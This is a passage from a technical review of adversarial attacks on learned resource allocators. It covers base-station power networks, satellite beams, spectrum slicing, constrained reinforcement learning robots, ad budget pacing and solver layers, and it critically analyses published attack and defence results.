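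Random variation in the test cases can't easily explain a gap of 10 points. Even if the four cells add no independent information and only the 500 arrangements count, each of these rates should vary by less than 2 points between samples. More likely, the authors retrained the networks for the second paper. Two training runs on the same data can produce different parameters, and so different margins. Neither paper discusses the discrepancy or gives a range over several training runs. A difference of a few points between two rows of the table therefore means little, but the gap between chosen and random shifts is far too large to be explained by variation between training runs.

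The discrepancy also changes the comparison with random shifts. The attack on this network was 11 times as successful as random shifts in 2021 and 5 times as successful in 2022.

### Would the cap hold without an attacker?

Before the attack, all 500 arrangements gave feasible totals in every cell, but the random shifts suggest that the networks do not always respect the cap in normal use.

If the simulation scatters phones evenly over the cells, moving every phone 28 centimetres in a random direction produces an arrangement just as typical as the original. The overall share of infeasible arrangements therefore stays the same, so as many arrangements must become feasible as become infeasible. On the large network in 2022, 18 per cent of the feasible arrangements became infeasible. For the same number to become feasible, there must be at least 18 infeasible arrangements for every 100 feasible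 ones. The natural violation rate, with no attacker involved, is therefore at least 18 / 118, or about 15 per cent.

With a natural rate of 15 per cent, the chance of drawing 500 feasible arrangements in a row is practically zero. The researchers must therefore have chosen feasible test cases, unless the phones' positions follow some pattern that random shifts disturb. The papers' wording fits the first explanation. Manoj and colleagues (2021) write that they "made sure" the clean cases were feasible, and describe generating data that produces only feasible outputs for both networks.

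Selecting such cases is a fair way to isolate the effect of an attack, because every breach then comes from the shift. However, the 500 cases cannot show how often the network exceeds the cap without an attack. Because it trained on totals of exactly 500 milliwatts, the network may sometimes exceed 500 on its own, and the selection would hide those failures. If so, an operator who installed the large network would need to check its output even if nobody attacked it.

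### Attacks through a substitute network

Manoj and colleagues also ran black-box attacks using a substitute network, mostly with the small network as the substitute and the large one as the victim.

| Substitute and victim | Precoding | ε (metres) | Attack | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large, 2021 | MR | 0.2 | 25% | 9% |
| Small to large, 2021 | MR | 0.3 | 44% | – |
| Small to large, 2021 | MR | 0.4 | 59% | 22% |
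| Small to large, 2021 | M-MMSE | 0.2 | 9% | 9% |
| Small to large, 2021 | M-MMSE | 0.3 | 11% | 11% |
| Small to large, 2021 | M-MMSE | 0.4 | 13% | 14% |
| Small to large, 2022 | MR | 0.3 | about 45% | under 15% |
| Small to large, 2022 | M-MMSE | 0.3 | 20–30% | – |
| Large to small, 2022 | Both | 0.1–0.3 | under 10% | similar |

Under MR at ε = 0.2, shifts taken from the substitute broke the cap almost three times as often as random ones. This rate was still far below the 85 per cent that an attacker with full knowledge achieved on the same network.

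Under M-MMSE in 2021, the shifts borrowed from the substitute did no better than random ones at any size, and at ε = 0.4 they did slightly worse. The large network still exceeded the power cap in 9 to 14 per cent of cases, but only because almost any movement of the phones pushes some of its totals over. Without the random results for comparison, a reader might attribute those breaches to the attack.

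The 2022 rates under M-MMSE are higher, at 20 to 30 per cent for ε = 0.3. Random shifts of 0.2 had already broken the large network's cap in 18 per cent of cases that year, so the substitute may again have contributed little. The single-step attack did best, reversing the order of the white-box tests. This is plausibly because 40 steps fit the shift to peculiarities of the substitute that the victim doesn't share, while one step follows what the two networks have in common.

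When the large network was the substitute instead, the attack failed under both schemes. Its success rate stayed below 10 per cent at every size, and Manoj and colleagues found little difference from random shifts. So a more powerful substitute didn't make the attack better, and the outcome depended mainly on how fragile the victim was. The researchers caution that their findings on precoding rest on only two designs and need averaging over several runs.

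### One shift for every arrangement

The tailored attacks require the locations of all 20 phones, and Millán Santos and colleagues doubted that an attacker could find them. An attacker who listens to unencrypted network broadcasts can locate a phone only roughly. If the attacker also sends the phone messages through a social app, they can work out which cell it is in. To locate it within the cell, the attacker has to impersonate parts of the network and request signal reports from the phone, which the researchers consider too complex to be a reasonable part of this attack.

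They looked instead for a universal perturbation, a fixed list of 40 shifts that raises the total power wherever the phones are. The attacker prepares it in advance by one of two methods, using 1,500 phone arrangements from the training data.

The accumulation method starts with no shift and goes through the 1,500 arrangements in turn. Whenever the current shift doesn't break the cap for an arrangement, the method finds the smallest extra one-step shift that does, by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes. It adds this to the running total and trims any coordinate that has moved by more than ε. It then makes further passes through the arrangements, up to a set limit.

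The other method uses principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction that best summarises a set of data. It computes the gradient of the total power for each of the 1,500 arrangements, which gives 1,500 lists of 40 numbers. It extracts the direction that these gradients share most strongly, v, and moves every coordinate by the full ε according to its sign:

shift = ε · sign(v)

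This works only if the gradients for different arrangements point in somewhat similar directions. If each arrangement needed unrelated movements to raise the total, the shared direction would be weak and the fixed shift would do no better than a random one.

The gradients did have something in common. The universal attack broke the small network's cap in up to 60 per cent of cases with full knowledge of that network, and in up to 40 per cent with the large network as a substitute. Principal component analysis worked better than accumulation in both tests and was faster, taking about 6 minutes per cell compared with 48. Changing the number of arrangements altered the rates by only about 3 percentage points. As expected, the tailored attacks remained stronger.

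These maximum rates presumably come from the largest shifts tested, with ε at or near 1, which moves a phone by as much as 1.4 metres. Manoj and colleagues had kept ε below 0.5 because a base station might detect larger shifts from its own rough estimate of each phone's position. The larger shifts may also explain why the substitute attack worked here when the same pairing had failed in Manoj and colleagues' tests, which stopped at 0.3. Millán Santos and colleagues also repeated each construction many times (50, for example) and kept the shift that caused the most breaches. They don't specify whether they used the test cases to choose it. If they did, the rates are somewhat too high for new arrangements.

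An attacker can use the universal attack without knowing the phones' current positions, but still needs a collection of realistic arrangements and a network trained on the solver's answers to them. In the experiment, both came from the victim's own training data. The attacker must also know which phone fills which place in the input, because the list assigns a particular movement to each place.

Still, a fixed shift that works for most arrangements has the practical advantage of not needing precise positions. The ordinary error in satellite positioning is several times the size of the shifts in the table, so an attacker who fakes the signals without access to what the network finally receives would be tailoring the shift to slightly wrong positions.

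### What a breach would do to a real base station

All three papers report how often total transmit power exceeds 500 milliwatts, but not by how much, so the excess behind a violation rate of 96 per cent could be trivial or serious.

There is some reason to expect small excesses. If the solver's answers always add up to exactly 500 milliwatts, as in the training data that Sahay and colleagues describe for this problem, a network that imitated it perfectly would also total 500 wherever the phones were. The attacker could then redistribute power between phones, but not raise the total. Any rise would come from the network's errors in imitating the solver, which are small in a well-trained network. This argument only shows what is likely, and publishing the totals already computed would settle the question.

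The effect of an infeasible output depends on the equipment. Manoj and colleagues write that it makes the system collapse, but their simulation stops at the network's output. If 500 milliwatts is the amplifier's limit, it can't transmit 520. The base station has to reject the instruction, cut off the excess, or scale all five powers down, and the phones then get a poorer division of power or a short interruption. If the cap is a licence condition set below the hardware's limit, and nothing checks the instruction, the base station transmits the excess, which may interfere with other users.

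The 2022 paper gives the only figures on service, from a quality attack meant to lower the total power of the small network under MR, with ε = 0.5. In the median case, the phones' combined data rate per unit of bandwidth fell from about 50 to about 45 bits per second per hertz, a loss that an operator would notice but that is far from a collapse. Manoj and colleagues also tested two defences, retraining on attacked inputs and rescaling the output.

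The evidence also covers only one simulated layout with a fixed number of phones, one rule for dividing power, and two closely related network designs, all studied by one research group. The data and designs are public, so others can check the results. The experiments show that a network trained only to imitate a solver can break a simple, fixed cap after input changes too small to matter for the true best allocation, but they don't show how common this is among power-allocation networks.

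### A satellite network that hardly reacted

In *Beam Hopping Low Earth Orbit Satellite Resource Allocation for Differentiated Services*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that controls a satellite's transmissions and found almost no effect on its performance, which seems to conflict with earlier results.

Their simulated satellite orbits at 508 kilometres and serves 60 users on the ground. It can aim up to eight beams at once and has 250 watts to divide among them. Every 10 milliseconds, a network with about 780,000 parameters decides where to point the beams and how much power each one gets. The authors trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines energy efficiency, urgent traffic delivered and fairness between users.

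Zheng and colleagues attacked the network with the fast gradient sign method, a multi-step version of it, and projected gradient descent from random starting points. The reward stayed almost the same under all three, at every power setting they tested. The attacker could change only the link gains, which describe how well each beam's signal reaches each user, by up to 10 per cent. That is less than half a decibel, a small change in radio terms. With one link gain per user, only about 60 of the network's 1,200 inputs were open to attack. The rest, including the queues of waiting data and the users' locations, stayed correct.

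This attack maximised a quantity that rises as the network becomes less likely to choose its original beams and powers, and didn't target the power limit. An attack can succeed by that measure and barely reduce performance, because the new choice can be nearly as good. *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024) makes the same point about a network that assigns phones to cells. Moving a phone to its second-best cell counts as a changed decision but may hardly disturb the service. The attack in that paper is therefore designed to crowd many phones into a few cells and leave others underused.

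An attack on the satellite's power limit would have failed in any case, because the design makes a breach impossible. The network doesn't output watts. It outputs the settings of a Dirichlet distribution, a random generator of shares that are never negative and always add up to one. The satellite then computes the power of each beam as

P = 250 × (0.8 / number of active beams + 0.2 × share)

With eight beams, the first term gives each beam 25 watts regardless of the network's output. Only the remaining 50 watts depend on the shares, which can't add up to more than one, so the total can't exceed 250 watts. The number of beams can't exceed its limit either, because the satellite takes only the eight locations with the highest scores.

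The same formula probably helps explain why the reward stayed steady, because an attacker who fully controlled the shares could still redirect only a fifth of the power. The authors credit the inputs that stayed correct and the ranking of locations, since a small change in scores matters only if it changes the top eight. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but they could do so by repeating the attack with the fixed portion set to zero, or with every input open to change.

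The two results are therefore compatible. The base-station network's output has no built-in limit, so the network can only learn to respect its power cap, and the attack targeted that cap. The satellite network has a built-in formula that enforces the cap, and the attack on it had a different target. Its stable reward is some evidence that it can withstand a limited kind of attack on the quality of its allocations, but doesn't show that satellite networks would stay within their limits without the formula.

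### Attacks on schedulers and shared spectrum

Other recent work on radio resources also uses designs that enforce the main limit, so the attacks target service instead. In *FGGM* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a base station with many antennas chooses which users may transmit at the same time. It can serve only a limited number at once, and an exact method would take too long to find the best group, so a trained network makes the choice. The software converts the network's output into one of the permitted groups, so false data can produce a bad group but never one that is too large.

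The attackers in this case are ordinary users who misreport their channel measurements, which the base station accepts without checking. They have a copy of the network but don't know what the victims report. The copy includes the average and spread of each input during training, which the attackers use to estimate the range of the victims' reports. To choose their false reports, they use a technique from the formal verification of neural networks that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs over a range of inputs. They search for reports that lower the upper bound on every output that would let a victim transmit.

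As with the universal perturbation, the attackers compute one set of false data and reuse it. This method covers a continuous range of arrangements, whereas Millán Santos and colleagues relied on a sample. A single attacker cut a victim's data throughput by up to 9.5 per cent, and the loss reached 70 per cent when half of the users were attackers. The threat model is more realistic in one respect than faking the positions of 20 phones, because each attacker falsifies only their own reports.

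If the operator has promised a minimum level of service, that minimum is also a limit. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, study a base station that shares 11 blocks of spectrum among three services, or "slices": mobile broadband, which needs 5 blocks; low-latency links, which need 3; and small connected devices, which need 1. Each service's agreement guarantees that a minimum share of its requests will succeed within a moving window of 20 time slots, along with a minimum average data rate. The minimum share is 85 per cent for broadband, 95 per cent for low-latency links and 80 per cent for connected devices. The block limit cannot be broken, because the system gives no service in a slot where the network tries to exceed it.

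The attacker can jam up to 5 spectrum blocks at a time, enough to block either broadband alone or the low-latency links and small devices together, which need 4. A second learning network chooses the targets. It monitors radio traffic to determine how many blocks the base station has available and receives a reward for each transmission that fails because of the jamming. It learned to target the low-latency links and the small devices, and both had similarly high rates of broken agreements. Broadband was hardly affected.

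The numbers in the agreement help to explain this choice. Low-latency requests arrive in 40 per cent of slots, so a window of 20 slots contains about eight. If one fails, the success rate drops to 87.5 per cent, below the required 95. A single jammed transmission can therefore put the service in breach until the failure leaves the window 20 slots later. Broadband has about 12 requests per window and can lose one without falling below 85 per cent.

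However, most of this damage comes from the jamming itself, not from misleading the allocator. A jammed transmission would fail even under a perfect scheduler. The three services need only 9 of the 11 blocks, so on these figures the network can serve all of them in every slot and rarely faces a hard choice. Jamming does lower the reward from which the network learns, and Tashman and Cherkaoui found that the reward took some time to return to normal after the attack stopped. Part of that delay is automatic, because the failed requests have to leave the 20-slot window before the agreement counts as met again. To measure how far the attack corrupted the network's decisions, they would need to jam a fixed, non-learning scheduler in the same way and compare the two.

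## How are limits on a running total attacked?

Suppose a firm has a cloud computing budget of $3,000 a month and lets a learned allocator check the job queue each morning and decide how many servers to rent. If an attacker falsifies the queue reports so that the allocator spends $104 a day instead of $100, the firm ends the month $120 over budget, though no daily bill stands out.

Researchers model such problems as a constrained Markov decision process. Each action that the policy picks earns a reward (the jobs finished that day), incurs a cost (the dollars spent) and leads to a new state (the jobs left in the queue). The policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost at or below a threshold, κ:

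maximise V_r subject to V_c ≤ κ, where V_c = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs of successive steps, E is the average over many runs, and V_r is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later steps count less, which keeps an endless sum finite.

The discount and the average both make this limit differ from an ordinary budget. With γ = 0.99, a dollar spent on day 30 counts as only 75 cents, so a firm would set γ to 1 over a fixed month. Because the threshold applies to the average, a policy can satisfy it by spending $2,400 in half the months and $3,600 in the other half.

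### Why more reward can mean a broken limit

Liu and colleagues study an attacker that corrupts only what the policy observes. They call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the limit. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no policy that respects the limit can earn more than the best one that does. For the firm, any policy that finishes more jobs than the best affordable one must spend more than $3,000 a month on average.

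Liu and colleagues use tempting policies to prove that the best permitted policy uses its whole allowance. Suppose the best permitted policy spent only $2,800 a month on average, and a tempting policy spent $3,600. The firm could toss a weighted coin at the start of each month and use the tempting policy a quarter of the time. Average spending would be 0.25 × $3,600 + 0.75 × $2,800 = $3,000, which is permitted, and the mixture would finish more jobs than the supposedly best policy.

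This argument needs a policy that stores the result of the coin toss all month, so the proof covers a larger class of policies, which can store one extra yes-or-no value. Without the coin toss, if servers come only on monthly contracts of $2,800 or $3,600, a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state has to leave $200 unspent. Liu and colleagues reply that in most environments ordinary policies can reach every cost between two attainable ones. This shows that some ordinary policy costs exactly κ, but not that it is the best permitted policy.

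They call an attack effective if it raises the expected total cost, and stealthy if it doesn't lower the expected total reward. An effective attack doesn't always break the limit. For example, raising the firm's spending from $2,000 to $2,500 would count as effective even though $2,500 is within the limit. An effective attack is certain to break the limit only when the policy already uses its full allowance.

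The paper proposes two attacks. The maximum-cost attack looks for false observations that make the total cost as high as possible, and the maximum-reward attack does the same for reward. The operator also wants high reward, but the best permitted policy already earns as much as any policy can within the limit, so an attack that raises its reward must break the limit.

An attacker could, for example, make the firm's queue look longer than it is. The allocator then rents extra servers and jobs finish sooner, so the firm sees better performance than usual and may not notice the extra spending until it gets the bill. Liu and colleagues count an attack that increases reward as stealthy because operators usually set alarms for poor performance and rarely for unusually good performance.

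The guarantee holds only for the best permitted policy. A trained network is usually somewhat worse, so a false observation could happen to correct one of its mistakes and raise its reward without increasing the running total.

Either attack requires a critic, a network that predicts the total future cost or reward of taking a given action in a given state. At each step, the attacker tries a shifted observation, finds the action that the policy would take, and gets the critic's prediction for that action in the true state. The attacker then improves the shift by projected gradient descent. Because the critic's predictions are for a policy that nobody attacks, the attacker chooses each false observation as if no others will follow. Planning several false observations together might do more harm.

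### How much damage the theory allows

In full, Liu and colleagues' bound for a single false observation is

extra expected cost ≤ 2Lε · (p·C + γC / (1 − γ))

L measures how quickly the policy's choices change with its observations: a shift of size ε moves at most a fraction Lε of the probability from some actions to others. C is the highest possible cost of one step, and p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state (one with a cost) at the next step. For L = 0.5, ε = 0.05, p = 0.1, C = 1 and γ = 0.99,

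2 × 0.5 × 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.99 / 0.01) = 0.05 × (0.1 + 99) ≈ 4.96

The immediate danger contributes 0.005 to this figure, and the long horizon contributes 4.95. The horizon term assumes that one wrong action can lead to a state where every later step has the maximum cost, even though the attack is over and the policy receives correct observations again. If the policy can recover, so that its expected future cost is never above 5 from any state, the same derivation gives a bound of 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.99 × 5) ≈ 0.25, about a twentieth of the original.

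Liu and colleagues take the p term as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. That may be good advice, but the formula barely supports it, because setting p to zero lowers the bound in this example by a thousandth.

When the attacker falsifies every observation, the bound on the total cost becomes

κ + 2LεC · (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) · (p + γ/(1 − γ))

With the same numbers, the bound is κ + 5,401, which rules nothing out because no policy's discounted total can exceed C/(1 − γ) = 100. The paper calls the bound tight because it shrinks to κ as ε or L approaches zero. In this example, it drops below 100 only when ε is below about 0.005. An operator would learn more from testing the attacks than from this bound.

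### Attacks on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested a simulated car, a drone and a four-legged "ant", each on two tasks. In the running task, the robot earns reward for speed but must stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. In the circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. Each step that breaks a rule adds 1 to a running total, and training set a limit of 5 per episode. The training method penalizes violations and adjusts the size of the penalty according to how the policy's total compares with the limit.

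The table gives the average cost per episode. The "action change" attack is an older method that makes the policy's action as different as possible from its normal one. The perturbation bound was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the others.

| Task | Steps | No attack | Random | Action change | Maximum cost | Maximum reward | Change in reward under maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
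| Car, running | 200 | 0.2 | 17 | 0.04 | 184 | 184 | +11% |
| Drone, running | 100 | 0 | 21 | 48 | 79 | 79 | +4% |
| Ant, running | 200 | 1.3 | 2 | 7 | 66 | 121 | +2% |
| Car, circle | 300 | 1.3 | 30 | 5 | 39 | 89 | −34% |
| Drone, circle | 300 | 4.6 | 14 | 42 | 24 | 20 | −83% |
| Ant, circle | 300 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 67 | 81 | +24% |

Without an attack, every policy kept its average cost below 5, and four of the six stayed below 1.5. This left a margin below the limit, contrary to the theory of the best policy, yet the attacks still put the car over the limit in 92 per cent of its running steps. A thin margin therefore can't explain most of the damage here, and the policies' sensitivity to false observations matters more.

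The maximum-reward attack produced clearly higher cost than the maximum-cost attack in three tasks. A perfect maximum-cost attack would always produce at least as much cost, so the version tested must have missed inputs that would have raised the cost further. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the quality of the critics. The maximum-reward attack was stealthy in four tasks, but in the other two, reward fell so far that an operator would notice.

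They also tried the attack used in most earlier research, which lowers reward. On the four tasks they report, it cut reward by 11 to 64 per cent, but average cost stayed between 0 and 1.2. A robot that slows down or wanders off course often ends up further from the limit. A tester who tried only this attack would wrongly conclude that the limit was safe.

Policies trained with three other safe reinforcement learning methods also broke the limit in the car tasks, with average costs between 14 and 168 under the two new attacks.

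### Training on the attacks

As a defence, Liu and colleagues trained new policies on observations that one of the two attacks had falsified. They raised ε gradually because a strong attack at the start can stop a policy from exploring. The next table shows the policies trained under the maximum-reward attack. "Worst cost" is the higher of the average costs under the two attacks.

| Task | Worst cost, ordinary training | Worst cost, trained under attack | Reward lost when nobody attacks |
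|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 184 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone, running | 79 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant, running | 121 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circle | 89 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone, circle | 24 | 6.8 | 49% |
| Ant, circle | 81 | 5.7 | 34% |

The defence removed most of the excess cost, though three of the six policies still went slightly over 5. But the operator gives up the reward every day, even when there is no attack.

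Training under the maximum-cost attack reduced the reward by a similar amount, 10 to 56 per cent. In theory, a policy that respects the limit under the exact maximum-cost attack respects it under any attack of the same size, but this guarantee doesn't cover the approximate search used here. The trained policies stayed below 5 under the maximum-cost attack in all six tasks, but the maximum-reward attack pushed them above 5 in five of the six.

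### An attack built from recordings

The attacks so far require the target policy and critics trained for it. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, built an attack that needs neither. Their attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulated copy of the task, and uses them to train three models:

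- a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action
- a substitute policy, which practises the task in the simulated copy
- a constraint score, which is low for states in the recordings and high for states that only the substitute policy visits.

The score is based on the idea that a safe controller avoids certain states, many of which are dangerous. The attacker never learns the actual limit. During the attack, they shift the current observation, feed it to the substitute policy, predict the next observation with the dynamics model, and follow the gradient towards a higher constraint score. After 25 small steps, they send the shifted observation to the real controller.

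Fan and colleagues tested this attack on five simulated tasks at three perturbation sizes each. On the car's running task, the largest perturbations raised the average cost from 0.1 to 257 in episodes of up to 300 steps. The attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of the 15 conditions, and more than both of Liu and colleagues' attacks in 7, although those attacks had access to the target. But on the drone's running task with ε = 0.10, it caused an average cost of 66, while random noise caused about 129.

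To check that the constraint score mattered, they replaced it with scores trained on shuffled labels. In the car's circle task, the average cost fell from 101 to 53, compared with 39 for random noise. The test used gradients from the real policy, so it doesn't measure the full black-box attack.

The recordings can come from a similar controller instead of the target. In 11 pairings of separately trained policies for the same task, recordings from one policy worked about as well against the other policy as that policy's own recordings did. Keeping a controller's logs secret is therefore a weak defence if recordings of a similar controller are available.

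Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. They altered the encoded camera image and motion readings inside the robot's software, which a real attacker could do only after breaking into that software. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random noise of the same size and in all 20 runs without an attack.

### When a lower total hides more harm

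Total cost is the average cost per step times the number of steps, so an attack that ends an episode early can lower the total while doing more harm. Fan and colleagues found this on the drone's circle task. As the attack size ε rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent. The total cost fell at the larger attack sizes.

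The same could happen with a budget. Suppose false reports make the allocator spend $200 a day, and the provider suspends the account after ten days. The month's bill is $2,000, which is under the $3,000 budget, but the firm has spent at double the planned rate and has no servers for 20 days. Fan and colleagues therefore report the cost per step and the share of episodes that end early alongside the total. When the physical robot leaves the track, they also count each remaining step of the episode as a violation.

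Early crashes may explain an odd result in Liu and colleagues' experiments. On the drone's circle task, their two attacks caused less cost than the older one, and reward fell by about 80 per cent. A drone that crashes early earns little reward and has few steps in which to break the limit. They don't report how long those episodes lasted, so this explanation is a guess.

Fan and colleagues also tested policies that Liu and colleagues had released, including some trained under attack. At ε = 0.10, the policies trained under attack had average costs of 65 to 67 on the car's circle task, compared with 97 for ordinary training. On the drone's running task, they did worse than ordinary training, with average costs of 108 to 210 compared with 66. The test is somewhat unfair to the defence, because the shifts were larger than those in Liu and colleagues' training, twice as large for the car and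 four times as large for the drone.

The two papers report conflicting results for another defence, which penalises a policy for acting differently on true and shifted observations. Against one version, the attack from recordings caused an average cost of only 0.8 on the car's circle task. But Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack caused a cost of 91 on policies of that type, with shifts half as large. Unless the individual policies differed a great deal, the low figure is better evidence that the new attack is limited than that the policy is safe.

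### What carries over to allocation

The link between reward and cost should carry over well, because using more of a resource usually provides more service. In the robot tasks, however, the cost is the number of steps in which the robot breaks a rule, and each breach is visible when it happens. With a budget, every dollar the firm spends is legitimate and only the total can be too high, though a simple ledger would reveal the extra daily $4 before the end of the month.

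Most published studies of attacks on reinforcement-learning allocators do not measure whether the attack breaks a limit on a running total. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) attacks a policy that assigns blocks of spectrum to phones in an open radio access network, a type of mobile network in which operators can combine equipment and control software from different suppliers. The simulation had 4 base stations and 40 phones. The attacker uses fake phones and jamming to distort the signal measurements that the policy observes, and searches step by step for a distortion that changes the policy's decision.

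The share of successful block assignments, which the paper calls the packet delivery rate, fell from 82.58 to 22.26 per cent. That is a fall of 60 percentage points, or 73 per cent of the original rate. The paper wrongly gives the decline as 77.74 per cent, which is 100 minus 22.26. It also reports that low-latency services lost 40 per cent of their data rate, calculated from 0.05 and 0.03 megabits per second. Because these two rates are rounded, the true loss could be anywhere between about 22 and 55 per cent.

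Ergu and colleagues measured lost service, but they don't report whether the attack broke any of the allocator's limits. These limits include a minimum and maximum power for each block and a rule that each block goes to exactly one phone. If the operator had promised a delivery rate of, say, 80 per cent over time, the same result would severely breach that running limit.

Tashman and Cherkaoui measured breaches of running limits in their jamming study, because each service's agreement covers a moving window. Breaches were negligible without jamming. After the jamming stopped, broadband returned to compliance faster than the low-latency and small-device services.

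The training reward includes the service agreements. Serving all three services in one slot adds 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.3 points, and each broken agreement subtracts 2. Two broken agreements subtract 4 points per slot, about three times the most the allocator can gain, so the reward mostly tracks violations. An earlier design without this penalty had a higher reward in the same comparison. The two rewards use different formulas, so this doesn't make the earlier design better, but it shows how a measure based on throughput alone can look good while the allocator is breaking agreements.

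Neither of these two studies tested the maximum-reward attack on an allocator, although suitable targets exist. *SafeSlice* (2025) applies safe reinforcement learning to the same problem of dividing spectrum between services with agreements. Its stated concern is that policies trained in simulation may make harmful decisions in real networks, especially in unfamiliar situations. An attacker who falsifies observations would deliberately look for such situations.

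### Budgets in online advertising

The closest real equivalent to the monthly budget is in online advertising. Advertisers bid for each chance to show an advertisement, and because these chances come too often for a person to decide every bid, they use software. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2022) describes an advertiser setting a budget and the most they would pay for each opportunity. The software multiplies those values by a common factor to get its bids, and learns from the auction results how to adjust the factor so that daily spending meets the target.

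The running total can also have a hard stop. In some simulations in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the bid is

bid = min( value / μ, budget − spending so far )

where μ is the factor that the software adjusts. If the software estimates an advertisement's value at $5 and μ is 1.25, it would normally bid $4, but with $3 left it bids $3. False estimates of value can make it buy the wrong advertisements or use up the budget by noon. They can't make it overspend, provided that its record of past spending is correct and it never pays more than its bid.

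Hostile rivals can't force one such bidder over its budget either. *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (2026) studies a bidder that adjusts its bids by a simple pacing rule while all its rivals conspire to win as often as possible. With the right starting bid, it never runs out of money. The paper also proves that the rivals can win at most

T · ρ_O / (ρ_L + ρ_O) + 3√T

of T auctions, where ρ_L and ρ_O are the average budgets per auction of the bidder and its rivals. If both sides have equal budgets, the rivals can win at most 5,300 of 10,000 auctions. This attack works through the rivals' bids and not through false data, and the most it can do is take away some wins.

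Learned bidders often have a second limit, a minimum return on the money they spend, which a spending cap can't enforce. *HALO* (2025), a learned bidding system, used about 99 per cent of its budget in tests, which would leave $30 of the firm's $3,000 unspent. When it also had to meet a minimum return, it succeeded in more than 90 per cent of cases, so it may sometimes fail even without an attacker. The return depends on what the advertisements are actually worth, so an attacker who inflates their estimated values could make such a system overpay while staying within budget.

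## Does an exact solver inside the system prevent the attack?

A solver that enforces a fixed cap never exceeds it, so a natural safeguard is to let a network do the estimating and a solver do the allocating. The solver then works on a problem of the form

minimise cost(x) subject to Ax = b and Gx ≤ h

where x is the allocation. Each row of the matrix A, with its entry in b, is an equation that must hold, and each row of G, with its entry in h, is a cap or a minimum. The solver may be exact, but some of these numbers come from the network, and an attacker who alters the network's input can change them.

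Engineers combine a neural network with an exact solver in two ways. In the first, the solver is the network's last layer, called an optimisation layer. The earlier layers read the input and output some of the numbers in the problem, and the solver returns the allocation. Training scores the allocation and passes corrections back through the solver, so the earlier layers learn whatever numbers lead to good allocations. (An optimisation layer differs from a layer that only corrects a network's finished allocation to meet known limits.) In the second, engineers train the network separately to forecast one quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, and a planner treats the forecast as the true figure.

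### Equations without an answer

Suppose two generators must supply 100 megawatts together, and the first must supply 20 more than the second:

x₁ + x₂ = 100
x₁ − x₂ = 20

The answer is 60 and 40. The coefficients form a matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its rank, the number of independent rows, is 2. If the second row changes to (0, 0), the second equation becomes 0 = 20, which no allocation can satisfy. The rank is then 1 and the matrix is singular. A solver that divides by the resulting zero returns NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result.

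The condition number, κ, measures how close a matrix is to this point. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, σmax / σmin, the most and the least the matrix can stretch a change in x. In the original example both are 1.41, so κ is 1. If the second row shrinks to (0.001, −0.001), σmin falls to 0.0014 and κ rises to 1,000. The right-hand side then has to be 0.02 to give the same answer, and an error of 0.001 in it changes the gap between the generators by one megawatt. A singular matrix has σmin = 0 and an infinite κ.

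Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond NaN*, looked for inputs that make a network output a singular matrix. Their attacker knows the network's parameters and can change the input by any amount, as long as it stays valid (an image's pixel values, for example, must stay between 0 and 1). They compared three methods:

- Zero a row or column. The attacker takes the current matrix, sets its first row or column to zero, and uses gradient descent to find an input that makes the network output this target.
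- Zero the smallest singular value. The search is the same, but the target is the nearest singular matrix, which lies at a distance of exactly σmin.
- Raise the condition number. The attacker has no target matrix and follows the gradient of log κ with respect to the input.

These attacks were tested on three tasks. The first is to assign random inputs to 50 bins under 40 or 50 learned equations. The second is to solve small "jigsaw" Sudoku puzzles from a picture in which coloured regions determine the rules. The third is to choose a car's speed and acceleration from a picture of a traffic sign and the car's current state. The table shows how often each attack produced NaN.

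| Task | Zero a row or column | Zero the smallest singular value | Raise the condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins, 40 equations | 100% | 0.67% | 85.33% |
| Bins, 50 equations | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 100% | 6.67% | 53.33% |
| Speed planning | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The third method often stalls at a condition number that is high but still low enough for the solver to work, even though the nearest singular matrix should in theory be the easiest target to reach. The attacker has to rebuild that matrix by multiplying three matrices, and rounding errors turn the zero singular value into a tiny non-zero number, so the target is no longer singular. A row of zeros needs no multiplication, so it stays exactly zero.

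These rates aren't comparable with those for the base station, where the attacker could move a phone by only a few centimetres. Wong and colleagues argue that the mere existence of an input that disables the system is a problem. With some tuning by hand, they also produced some attacks that changed pixels by at most 0.2 or 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The attack also requires the network to supply A. In ordinary Sudoku the rules are the same for every puzzle, so A is fixed and the attack doesn't apply. The researchers used the jigsaw version for this reason. A base station's power cap and a generator's rating are also constants, so an engineer can enter them in the solver directly. The risk arises when the coefficients depend on the situation, as when a network estimates how many jobs each server will finish.

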